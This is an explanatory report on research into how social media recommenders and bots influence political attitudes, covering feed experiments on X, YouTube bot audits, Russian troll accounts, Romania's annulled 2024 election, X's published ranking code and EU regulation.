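Researchers can change how an algorithm treats one kind of post without replacing the whole algorithm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X, without the platform's cooperation, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Their browser extension intercepted each participant's algorithmic feed, sent it to a server and showed the posts in a new order about three seconds later.

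A language model scored every political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The team treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. These posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

The study ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. After three days with their normal feeds, participants spent seven days in one of two experiments, each with its own comparison group. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. The other inserted hostile posts that aligned with the participant's own side, which increased exposure by 23%.

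Participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. With fewer hostile posts, ratings rose by 2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) relative to the comparison group. With more hostile posts, ratings fell by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. They took the final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know how long the changes lasted.

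The two effects are about the same size, although removing hostile posts changed exposure four times as much as adding them. Adding posts might have a larger effect for the same change in exposure, but the intervals are too wide to tell. If warmth changed in proportion to exposure, the added posts should have lowered it by only about 0.5 degrees, which is within the margin of error.

Participants also rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by about 5 points when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. Sadness changed in the same directions by about 4 points. These effects did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief. Most participants noticed no effect on their use of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

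This experiment measured feelings towards people in the other party, and does not show that anyone changed their mind about a policy. In the X algorithm experiment, opinions changed but affective polarisation did not. The findings are compatible because switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once, while Piccardi and colleagues changed the content most likely to affect hostility. Together, the experiments suggest that a feed can influence feelings and opinions separately, depending on what it promotes.

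The researchers chose the new ranking themselves, so the experiment, like the voting game with rearranged polls, is evidence for only the last step of model-mediated influence.

### Posts that conflict with users' values

If hostile posts get more reactions, an engagement-based recommender might learn to promote them without anyone intending it to. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for a related pattern among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024.

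Participants filled in a questionnaire based on 19 basic human values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A browser extension then collected posts from both of their feeds, and an AI model judged which values each post expressed. The accounts people followed generally matched the values they had reported. But the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to express other values, and this mismatch was larger for Democrats than Republicans.

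The team then examined what participants did on X over 24 hours. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that people mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. Their replies matched their values less closely, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values on average. Gault (2026) reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's algorithm weights them heavily.

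Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm treats their replies as a sign of interest, and it shows them more such posts. This resembles the closed loops in the models, but the study was observational and did not test it. Researchers could test it by having some users stop replying and checking whether their feeds change.

Part of the mismatch may have a simpler explanation. Suppose 20% of the posts from accounts that Ana follows express concern for nature, compared with 10% on X as a whole. If the algorithm filled half her feed with random posts from elsewhere on X, the share would drop to 15%. The algorithm would then seem to suppress one of Ana's favourite values, even though it had learned nothing from her replies. Petrova also reports that popular posts on X tended to fit Republican values more closely, so a feed that showed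 everyone more popular posts would produce a larger mismatch for Democrats.

The study compared the values in posts with the values of their readers. News reports presented it as evidence that X promotes content that makes people angry, but a post can conflict with someone's values without upsetting them. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) goes further and says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This doesn't fit the fact that likes and reposts are far more common than disagreeing replies. The study measured exposure and behaviour, not whether the feed changed anyone's feelings or opinions.

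It does offer some evidence about the engagement rules in the 2022 bot simulation. If people like what they agree with and sometimes reply to what they oppose, their behaviour is closest to the supplementary rule under which the bot had no detectable effect. The match is loose, because values are not the same as opinions on a single question, but it makes the null result harder to dismiss as an unrealistic special case.

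X may also have changed since the study. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had adjusted its algorithm and cut recommendations of anger-provoking content by a factor of about ten, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026).

### What YouTube's recommender adds to people's choices

On YouTube, it is hard to separate the recommender's effect from what viewers would have chosen anyway. Some earlier studies used automated accounts to follow recommendations and found that the videos had a political slant. Others followed real viewers over many months and found that their viewing of radical videos did not increase on average. Neither kind of study shows what the same person would have watched without the recommendations.

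*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts that imitated real people. These bots were used only for measurement and did not try to influence anyone. The team selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Some histories were almost entirely centrist, and others included varying amounts of far-right content.

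For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for people with centrist viewing histories and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender, if anything, makes viewing more moderate, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

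The experiment measures only exposure, because a bot has no opinions to change. It assumes that the real person's later choices reflect their own preferences, but that person had already been using YouTube with its recommendations. If an earlier recommendation had led them to a partisan channel that they kept watching, that viewing would still be counted as preference. The study therefore estimates how following further recommendations affects viewers with established habits. Like the experiments that switched algorithms off, it can miss how those habits began.

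In a second experiment, the team tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from far-right viewers' histories and then switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, regardless of the earlier history's length. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the 120-video history.

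A recommender that gives most weight to recent behaviour can quickly stop recommending what a person no longer watches, whereas an account that someone follows on X stays in their chronological feed until they unfollow it. A temporary change in recommendations may therefore affect a person for longer if it leads them to follow or subscribe to someone.

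## What bots have been measured to do on real platforms

The feed experiments changed a whole recommender for some of its users, whereas researchers who study bots on real platforms have mostly asked only whether people who came into contact with suspicious accounts changed more than people who did not. They have rarely found much difference. This is fairly good evidence about direct influence, but it covers little of what Pescetelli and colleagues proposed in 2022.

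### Russian accounts on Twitter

The best-studied accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg closely linked to the Russian government. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, its staff posed as Americans on social media and mostly supported Donald Trump. Employees ran many of the accounts in shifts, while software ran others.

Bail and colleagues (2020) surveyed Twitter users in autumn 2017 and checked which of them had interacted with these accounts. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) report in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* that Bail and colleagues found no evidence that the interactions substantially affected six political attitudes and behaviours. Pescetelli and colleagues use the term "minimal effect" for this failure to sway people who already hold strong views, and note that it also appears in research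 on election advertising and canvassing.

That study's data covered only one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. It also measured only interactions, which are a small part of exposure. Twitter counted 288 million views of the Russian accounts' content in the roughly ten weeks around the election, but only 1.4 million likes, replies and other interactions, or about one for every 200 views.

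For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines in between. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline contained 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

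Even the average of 4 is misleading, because most people had none. About 15 respondents (1%) accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. Among the Russian accounts, 1% produced 89% of the posts that reached anyone in the sample.

People usually saw the Russian accounts' posts because an ordinary user they followed had retweeted them, rather than because they followed a Russian account themselves. By election day, such retweets made up 75% to 80% of the exposure. A retweet shows the Russian account's own words, so any effect on the reader is direct influence, even though ordinary Americans did most of the distributing.

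Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure had changed more between the surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight policy issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The estimates for attitudes were around 0.05 standard deviations, and for 17 of the 18 outcomes the team could rule out effects above 0.2. That limit is fairly loose, since it doesn't rule out an effect as large as that of switching on X's algorithm, which moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations.

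The central estimate for votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. These figures apply only to Twitter users, who made up about a fifth of adults. If 0.78% of them had switched from Clinton to Trump, each changing the margin by two votes, the margin in the whole electorate would have moved by about 0.3 points, less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin, one of the deciding states. This calculation assumes that Twitter users vote as often as other people and that nobody outside Twitter was affected, so it leaves out any influence that Twitter users passed on to people who don't use it.

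The study is observational, and the team stresses that its estimates may not be causal. Because the most exposed people were mostly committed Republicans, the results provide little evidence about how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. They do show that few undecided voters saw many of the posts.

On Facebook, Russian troll content reached up to 126 million Americans, but it made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Misinformation Online*.

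### Bots in political arguments

Other researchers have looked for automated accounts of any origin. According to Pescetelli and colleagues' summary, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) found that human accounts were significantly more visible than unverified ones during political events. This casts doubt on the idea that bots are central to such events, but an account that only likes other people's posts can train a recommender without being visible to anyone.

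Aldayel and Magdy studied more than 4,000 Twitter users who had expressed a stance on one of seven topics, such as Brexit or abortion. They trained a program to predict each user's stance from the accounts the user followed or interacted with, then checked how many of the accounts most useful for prediction were bots. Bots contributed very little compared with human accounts, and the bots that users followed were more useful for prediction than those they replied to or retweeted. People tend to follow accounts they already agree with, so this doesn't prove that the bots influenced anyone. It does suggest that researchers who count only replies and retweets miss the stronger link between bots and users' stances, which is through following.

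For *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) collected 201,010 tweets about Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, from three weeks in late 2019. Their software classified nearly half of the accounts it checked as bots. They compared 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot with 184 similar users who had not, over the 30 days before and after the first contact.

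After contact with a bot, people's tweets became more negative than those of the comparison group. The change was largest among people who had been neutral about the protests, while opponents of the protests did not change. Contact with bots that imitate grassroots political movements led people to post about one extra tweet for every two encounters, while contact with other bots led them to tweet less.

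Support for the protests did not change detectably among people who had contact with bots. About 9% of them moved towards neutrality, compared with 10% of the others, and 7% switched sides, compared with 6%. The bots in this study seem to have affected the tone of the argument but not people's positions.

Even the effect on tone is uncertain, because people choose when to reply to a bot. Someone who starts arguing with strangers may already be in a worse mood that week. Comparing each person's tweets before and after contact accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for changes that happen at the same time as the reply. A quarrel with a human might also have had the same effect.

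The team also studied total tweet volume across the conversation. In three of four bursts of activity, the number of tweets from bots helped predict the number of tweets from humans shortly afterwards. This measure includes people who had no contact with a bot, which makes it more relevant to indirect influence. However, bots react faster than people, so if both respond to the same event, the bots' tweets come first and appear to cause the human tweets. The team controlled for retweets of major news outlets, which probably removes only part of this problem.

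All these data predate ChatGPT. Li and colleagues warn that even experts now find it almost impossible to tell bots built on language models from people. Such bots may be more persuasive, as the experiment with GPT-4o-mini suggests, but they also make this kind of study harder. If contact with a bot moves people by 1 point, and researchers put 20% of the people in each group there by mistake, the exposed group appears to move by 0.8 points and the unexposed group by 0.2. The measured difference falls to 0.6. Better bots could therefore appear to have less effect because researchers can't find them.

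### When the comparison group moves too

Most of these studies compare people who had more contact with the accounts to people who had less. In the town debating whether to close its main street, the bot might move residents who read its posts by 6 points, and everyone else by 5 because their neighbours repeat its arguments and the recommender now shows more complaints. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a difference of 1 point.

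If 10% of residents read the bot's posts, the town's average opinion has moved by 5.1 points. A researcher who assumed that only those residents changed their opinions would multiply 1 point by 10% and get 0.1 points, about a fiftieth of the true shift.

Statisticians call this problem interference. It occurs when one person's treatment affects other people, including those in the comparison group. Randomly choosing who reads the bot's posts would not solve it, and neither would surveying people before and after, because subtracting the comparison group's result still removes the 5 points that everyone shares.

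In the journal version of the 2022 simulation, nearly all agents moved 11 to 15 points. A survey comparing the most and least affected agents would have found a difference of at most 4 points.

On real platforms, it is hard to find people whom bots could not have reached. In the climate study, 54% of the messages that humans retweeted came from accounts classified as bots, so many people in the comparison group had probably read some bot messages. Li and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, which is right if bots affect everyone in the same direction.

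Studies of social media in general have the same limitation. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) combined two large surveys with records of people's online activity and found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. But if false claims also spread through television and conversation, people who rarely use these platforms could become less accurate too, and the comparison would miss that decline.

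Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose the tenth of residents who read the bot's posts move 6 points toward its position, while the other residents, irritated by the campaign, move 1 point away. The difference between the groups is 7 points, but the town's average has moved 0.3 points away from the bot's position.

### Designs that could capture indirect influence

One solution is to randomly assign the bot to some towns and not others, then compare the towns' average opinions. The table shows what different comparisons would find if 10% of residents read the bot, and it moved its readers' opinions by 6 points and their neighbours' by 5.

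| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Readers and non-readers in the same town | 1 point |
| Non-readers in towns with the bot and residents of towns without it | 5 points |
| All residents of towns with and without the bot, each town with its own recommender | 5.1 points |
| The same, but one shared recommender carries 4 of the 5 points to every town | 1.1 points |

The last row is difficult for model-mediated influence because, if all the towns use the same recommender, what it learns from the bot in one town can change the feeds in the others. To measure this influence, a platform would have to divide its users into regions and train a separate copy of the recommender on each region's data. People would still pass on some influence by talking to friends in other regions.

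Such an experiment also needs many communities. Suppose that the change in average opinion without any bot has a standard deviation of 5 points across towns. Researchers would need about 16 towns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and about 400 for a 1-point effect. Surveying more people in each town would not help much, because the variation is between towns.

Placing political bots in real towns would be unethical, but a platform that finds a network of fake accounts could remove them from randomly chosen regions first and from the others a few weeks later. Comparing the regions would miss any lasting effect the accounts had already had, and the platform would have to justify leaving them up in some regions even briefly.

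Almond and colleagues used Russian holidays as a natural experiment, which avoided the need to divide people into groups. Russian trolls take time off on these holidays, most of which have no significance for Americans. The team studied 2.9 million English-language tweets that Twitter had traced to the Internet Research Agency, and found that the number fell by 35% on Russian holidays. Daily betting-market prices for the 2016 election showed the Democrats' odds at their highest on those holidays and the Republicans' at their lowest.

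Because betting odds reflect the whole contest, this design could detect influence that spreads through peers or a recommender. But the evidence is weak, because there are only seven such holidays a year and the betting data cover two years before the election. The result therefore rests on about 14 days, and campaign news on a few of them could have produced the pattern. The holidays may also have interrupted other Russian operations, since a security firm had already noticed that a group of suspected state hackers didn't work on those days.

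Betting odds also don't directly measure how people vote. If the odds rise for one day and then fall back, it seems more likely that traders reacted to what they saw online than that millions of people changed their minds twice. Almond and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with successful interference, and it doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Researchers can also compare opinions before and after a platform changes its feed for everyone, as Facebook did with its emergency measures around the 2020 election. The difference would reflect both the measures' effects on everybody and the effects of the election.

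### What ranking teaches people who post

A recommender can also affect everyone by changing what people write. Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages with attention, people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everybody gradually changes (*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*).

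Suppose a shopkeeper in the town gets three likes for a calm post about parking and 40 for an angry one, and from then on writes angry posts. If researchers then give half the residents a chronological feed, both halves still read the shopkeeper's angry posts. Comparing the two halves measures the effect of ordering the posts differently, but it misses the effect of the shopkeeper's change in tone because both halves are exposed to it.

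If 20 of the 40 likes came from a bot, the bot helped teach the shopkeeper to write angrier posts, even if its likes had no effect on the ranking. Readers who have never seen the bot then get these posts from the shopkeeper, a real neighbour. This is not peer-relayed influence, because the shopkeeper's opinion may not have changed.

Clementson uses the argument to explain how small or mixed results on short-term persuasion could coexist with serious risks to the wider supply of information, but it doesn't show that those risks are real. The Reddit experiment with awards is weak evidence against a strong effect, because praise from a bot did not make people post more. However, that experiment measured how much people wrote, while Clementson's argument is about what they write. Researchers could test the argument by randomly changing how much attention people get for different kinds of post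 and comparing what they write over the following months.

### How large the hidden part could be

Interference could have hidden a large indirect effect from these studies, but the same data would also fit a small effect or none at all.

The example with 6 and 5 points is deliberately extreme. Contact with the bot adds 1 point for 10% of residents, which is an average push of 0.1 points. Suppose the rest of the movement comes from other residents, and that each person picks up a fraction $r$ of the town's average movement. The average movement $m$ is then

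$$m = 0.1 + r\,m, \qquad m = \frac{0.1}{1-r}$$

| Fraction picked up from others ($r$) | Movement of non-readers | Average movement of the town | Difference between readers and non-readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1 |

The comparison gives 1 point in every row, so it doesn't distinguish these towns. But peers multiply the bot's effect by 50 only if people absorb nearly all of any change around them. If they absorb half, the town moves by 0.2 points. Influence also has to last long enough for people to pass it on, and the chatbot experiments suggest that much of it fades.

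This limit does not apply to the recommender, because a bot can affect it without first persuading anybody. Still, a single account supplies a tiny share of the data on a large platform, and in *CoSimRec* a modest number of fake profiles had essentially no effect on what other people saw. One bot on a large platform therefore seems unlikely to shift opinions indirectly by several points, though a large coordinated network might do more.

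Indirect effects can also cancel out, because accounts on opposite sides may push the recommender in opposite directions, and people may argue back when they see a view spreading. An effect of 5 points on a whole country should be visible in opinion polls, unless something else moved opinion the other way at the same time. Polls could easily miss a shift of half a point, though that is enough to decide a close election.

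### Romania's annulled presidential election

The Romanian presidential election of 2024 shows how hard it is to establish that suspicious accounts changed votes. Călin Georgescu, an outsider, won the first round on 24 November. Authorities alleged that coordinated accounts had exploited TikTok's recommender to promote him. The Constitutional Court first validated the result, according to Mediafax's *2024* (2026), but annulled the whole election on 6 December. Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, according to Háromszék's *Két év ködben, avagy az államfő adóssága* (2026).

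The allegation combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The accounts acted together | Platform records of who controlled them and when they were active |
| They made TikTok show Georgescu's videos to more people | An estimate of what the recommender would have shown without their activity |
| The extra exposure changed votes | A comparison of voters or areas with more and less of that exposure, with allowance for interference |
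| They decided who reached the second round | An estimate of the changed votes, compared with the margin between candidates |

Proving the first claim would not prove the second, because a recommender also promotes videos that real people enjoy. High view counts would not prove the third, since people may watch a candidate they already support, or watch out of curiosity and vote for someone else. There was also only one election, so nobody can compare its result with the one Romania would have had without the accounts.

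Two years after Romania's 2024 presidential election was annulled, there was still no official report, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026). In Ungureanu's *Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului* (2026), a political scientist says it remains unclear what state institutions knew about Georgescu's campaign before the vote.

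On 23 November 2026, the nationalist party AUR published its own report on the annulment. The Presidential Administration replied that the report "brings no new arguments to the legal debate" (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). Later that week, President Nicușor Dan said that Russian interference had not been the legal ground for the annulment. Within hours, he clarified that Moscow had nevertheless tried to manipulate the election (Elbers, 2026, *2024*).

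These statements concern the court's reasons and Russia's intentions, and include no estimate of how many votes the accounts changed. Simina Tănăsescu, the president of the Constitutional Court, said in November 2026 that the ruling had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and artificial intelligence (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*). A court may decide that a risk to a fair election justifies acting before anyone can measure the effect, so its ruling is not a measurement of that effect.

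Eady and colleagues point out that influence campaigns can also succeed through the reaction they provoke. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) describes the annulment as the day that split Romania into opposing camps, each with its own explanation in the absence of clear evidence. Even if the TikTok accounts changed no votes, the response to them may have affected Romanian politics far more than their videos did.

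## How deployed recommenders differ from the models, and who can check them

The Romanian allegation depends on how TikTok's recommender responds to coordinated accounts, and outsiders can see little of that. X has published much more about its recommender. It released parts of the code in 2023 and 2025, then a rewritten version in January 2026, which it has kept adding to. We can therefore compare a working system with the models.

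### How X builds a feed

X (2026) says in the notes to its code that when someone opens the For You feed, the system collects recent posts from accounts the person follows and searches the rest of the platform for others. The search works much like matrix factorisation. One neural network turns the person's past reactions into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the posts with the highest inner products become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked.

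A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, ranks the rest. X adapted it from the language model Grok-1, but here it predicts behaviour instead of writing text. For each post, it estimates how likely this reader is to take each of 15 actions, from liking the post to reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\,P(a)$$

$P(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, and $w_a$ is its weight. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights, which X published in August 2026. The table applies four of them, with invented probabilities, to two posts that Carla might see.

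| Action | Weight | Calm post about parking | Angry post about the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Mark "not interested" | -43.2 | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.031** | **0.048** |

The angry post ranks higher, although Carla is half as likely to like it and more likely to dismiss it. If her chance of dismissing it rose to 0.1%, its score would fall to 0.027 and the calm post would rank higher. These weights favour posts that provoke replies, but only if few readers dismiss them.

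X's weights multiply the predicted probability that a reader will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. A report has a weight of -234, which led some users to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected this a day after the release, explaining that the average reader is over a thousand times more likely to like a post than to report it.

X then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow the author, and lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. It selects 50 posts but shows only 35, because later safety checks remove some, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

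The weights also change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the code, the X user Mick counts four changes to the "not interested" weight between August and early December 2026, which took it from -43.2 to -55.72.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) notes that X was the first very large platform to publish its recommender in this much detail. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. One of the clearer descriptions of TikTok's recommender comes from a regulator, the European Commission. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. These descriptions of Meta's and TikTok's systems are far too general to show what one account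 could do.

### What the differences mean for one account

The recommender in the 2022 simulation predicts one kind of engagement from one number, while X predicts many kinds from a person's history. More signals give a bot more ways to appear interested, and it can copy a link as easily as it can like a post. But copying a link at most trains the network to predict that accounts like the bot's tend to share posts like that one. It does not add 20 points to the post. The number of signals alone probably has little effect on a bot's reach, though no one seems to have published a measurement of this on a live platform.

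Personalisation should lower a bot's reach across the platform but raise it among people who behave like the bot. The simulation used one slope for all 100 agents. On X, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour, according to code comments reported by Antipov.

Those groups can be small. The September 2025 code sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, an average of roughly 140 accounts each if no account belongs to more than one. A single bot in a community of 140 would make up about the same share as the bot in the simulated network. However, individual communities may be much larger or smaller than the average, and a new bot that nobody follows might not belong to any.

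No one appears to have measured how far a bot's influence spreads through such a group on X. Faverjon and colleagues had to train their own recommender partly because Twitter's data interface did not show which items the platform had recommended to each user.

Retraining could increase or reduce the bot's influence. The 2022 recommender refits its regression as the simulation runs, so the bot's reactions can quickly affect everyone's feed. X's system uses each person's recent reactions whenever it builds their feed, but it learns from other people's reactions mainly when X retrains the network, and X's notes don't include a schedule for retraining.

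X also drops posts after 48 hours. If retraining is slow, a bot has little time to promote a particular post this way, though it could still affect which topics and authors the network favours. Frequent retraining would help a bot that reacts before many people have. The YouTube experiment with bots that changed their viewing habits measured only each bot's own recommendations, so it doesn't show how quickly one user's behaviour affects another's feed.

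A bot may not have to wait for retraining. In the September 2025 code, X looked up one measure of how well a post matched a reader's interests only if the post had at least nine likes. The newer code can boost little-seen posts by small accounts to around the 15th or 16th position in strangers' feeds. Mick reports that early likes help decide which posts get this boost, and that a post's first and 32nd likes each open another way for strangers to find it.

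If that is right, one artificial like could have a much larger effect than the bot's share of the data suggests. This seems the best reason to think a single account can affect other people's feeds on X. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes partly from an unofficial reading of code. X may also discount likes from suspicious accounts.

Defences against fake accounts should lower a bot's reach, but most of the models leave them out. X still shows posts with certain spam labels to the author's followers but doesn't recommend them to other users. Mick also describes automatic 30-day labels for replies that are posted within seconds or appear to be AI-written. X counts a person's negative reaction to a post only if the post appeared in their home feed, which makes it harder for a group to bury a post by sharing its link and reporting it.

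These measures hinder bots that post, reply or report. A bot that only likes posts in its own feed might get past them, because hiding its posts does not remove its likes from the training data. We do not know whether X discards such likes, and we have no public estimate of how much its defences reduce a bot's effect.

### What the code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer tested how much an outsider could learn from X's September 2025 release of about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the program or data behind it. They found 13 places where code in use depended on something X had not released. For example, the ranking models were missing, and all 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero.

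They also found 36 undefined settings in old code that the feed no longer used. An auditor who didn't check which code was still in use could easily have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

The treatment of paid checkmarks shows how a recommender can become harder to check. In 2023, the code multiplied the score of a Blue-verified account's post by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else, so anyone running a bot could try to buy reach with a subscription. By 2025 those multipliers no longer operated, but the ranking model used the account's verification status as an input. Verification may now help a lot, a little or not at all, and someone reading the code can't tell which.

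The August 2026 release added the missing weights, but it still lacks the live network's trained numbers, the prompts for labelling posts and several cutoffs, according to the anonymous list *What's missing*. The trained numbers matter most for model-mediated influence, because they hold whatever the recommender has learned from a bot. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann notes that earlier versions openly favoured Elon Musk's posts. A transformer could learn a similar preference without it appearing in any line of code.

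The release does include training code and synthetic data, so researchers could train a small copy of the recommender twice, once with one bot's reactions and once without them, and compare the resulting feeds. This would be close to the run missing from the 2022 simulation, with a much more realistic recommender, although synthetic users may not behave like real ones.

Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite third-party reviewers to check this, according to TechNews's *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

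### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators and researchers rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters in plain language |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate |
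| 38 | Offer at least one recommender option that does not use profiling |
| 40(3) | Explain the recommender's design, logic, functioning and testing if a regulator asks |
| 40(4) | Give vetted researchers non-public data for studying systemic risks |
| 40(12) | Give eligible researchers access to public data |

A feed without profiling can rank posts by popularity instead of date. In some of the *CoSimRec* simulations, coordinated accounts moved popularity rankings considerably. Offering a feed without profiling therefore limits targeting but doesn't necessarily protect people from artificial engagement.

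Enforcement has not yet resolved many questions about recommenders. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its checkmark design, advertising archive and handling of researchers' data access, not for its ranking. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features of Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

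On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which its recommender keeps showing someone similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok disputes this and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). This was the fifth preliminary finding in the TikTok proceedings, and none had yet led to far-reaching consequences for the company, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

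These findings concern mental health and compulsive use, not political opinions. Under the law, the Commission also doesn't have to measure how far the feed changed anyone's mind before finding that a company failed to assess or reduce a risk.

Access to data may do more for research on opinions, but it has started slowly. Regulators met the platforms on 19 May 2026 to help launch the first requests from vetted researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri and colleagues (2025) assess the early application of Article 40 and blame its problems on misaligned incentives, practical bottlenecks and the platforms' large advantage over universities in resources and information.

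### Audits that study the output

Most algorithm auditors never see the source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 audits in which only one, a study of news apps, inspected it.

Many auditors use test accounts, giving each one a fixed pattern of behaviour and recording what the platform shows it. If two accounts differ in only one habit, repeated differences between their feeds are good evidence of how the recommender responds to that habit. One such audit found that X's default timelines for new accounts leaned right during the 2024 US election. It couldn't show how many established users had similar feeds, or whether the slant affected anyone's opinions.

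Researchers can use browser extensions to record the feeds of real people and combine those records with surveys. But the participants are volunteers, and the extensions miss whatever they see in a phone app. In the experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off, only about one in eight people who completed the final survey also supplied their feeds.

Neither method easily shows what a recommender has learned from a bot, because all the accounts in the comparison use the same recommender. Randomising posts instead of people could help. A researcher could choose 1,000 new posts, have a test account like a random half of them, and compare how many people each half reached within two days. Muchnik and colleagues did something similar with votes on comments, but they measured ratings rather than reach.

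Any difference in reach would reflect both how the recommender responds to the artificial likes and how people respond to the visible like count. The platform might also object to the artificial likes. Even a clear result would be about reach, not opinions.

### The case for secrecy

Companies can reasonably argue that publishing everything would help manipulators. If X disclosed its exact spam cutoffs, someone running a network of bots could keep each account just below them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* discussed the risk of gaming after an earlier release, and Mick's thread now gives readers a long list of what the ranking rewards and penalises.

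In August 2026, X published a weight for replies that was ten times its weight for likes. Three months later, it added labels for posts written to attract replies. Publishing the weights may have encouraged such posts, but people were writing them long before.

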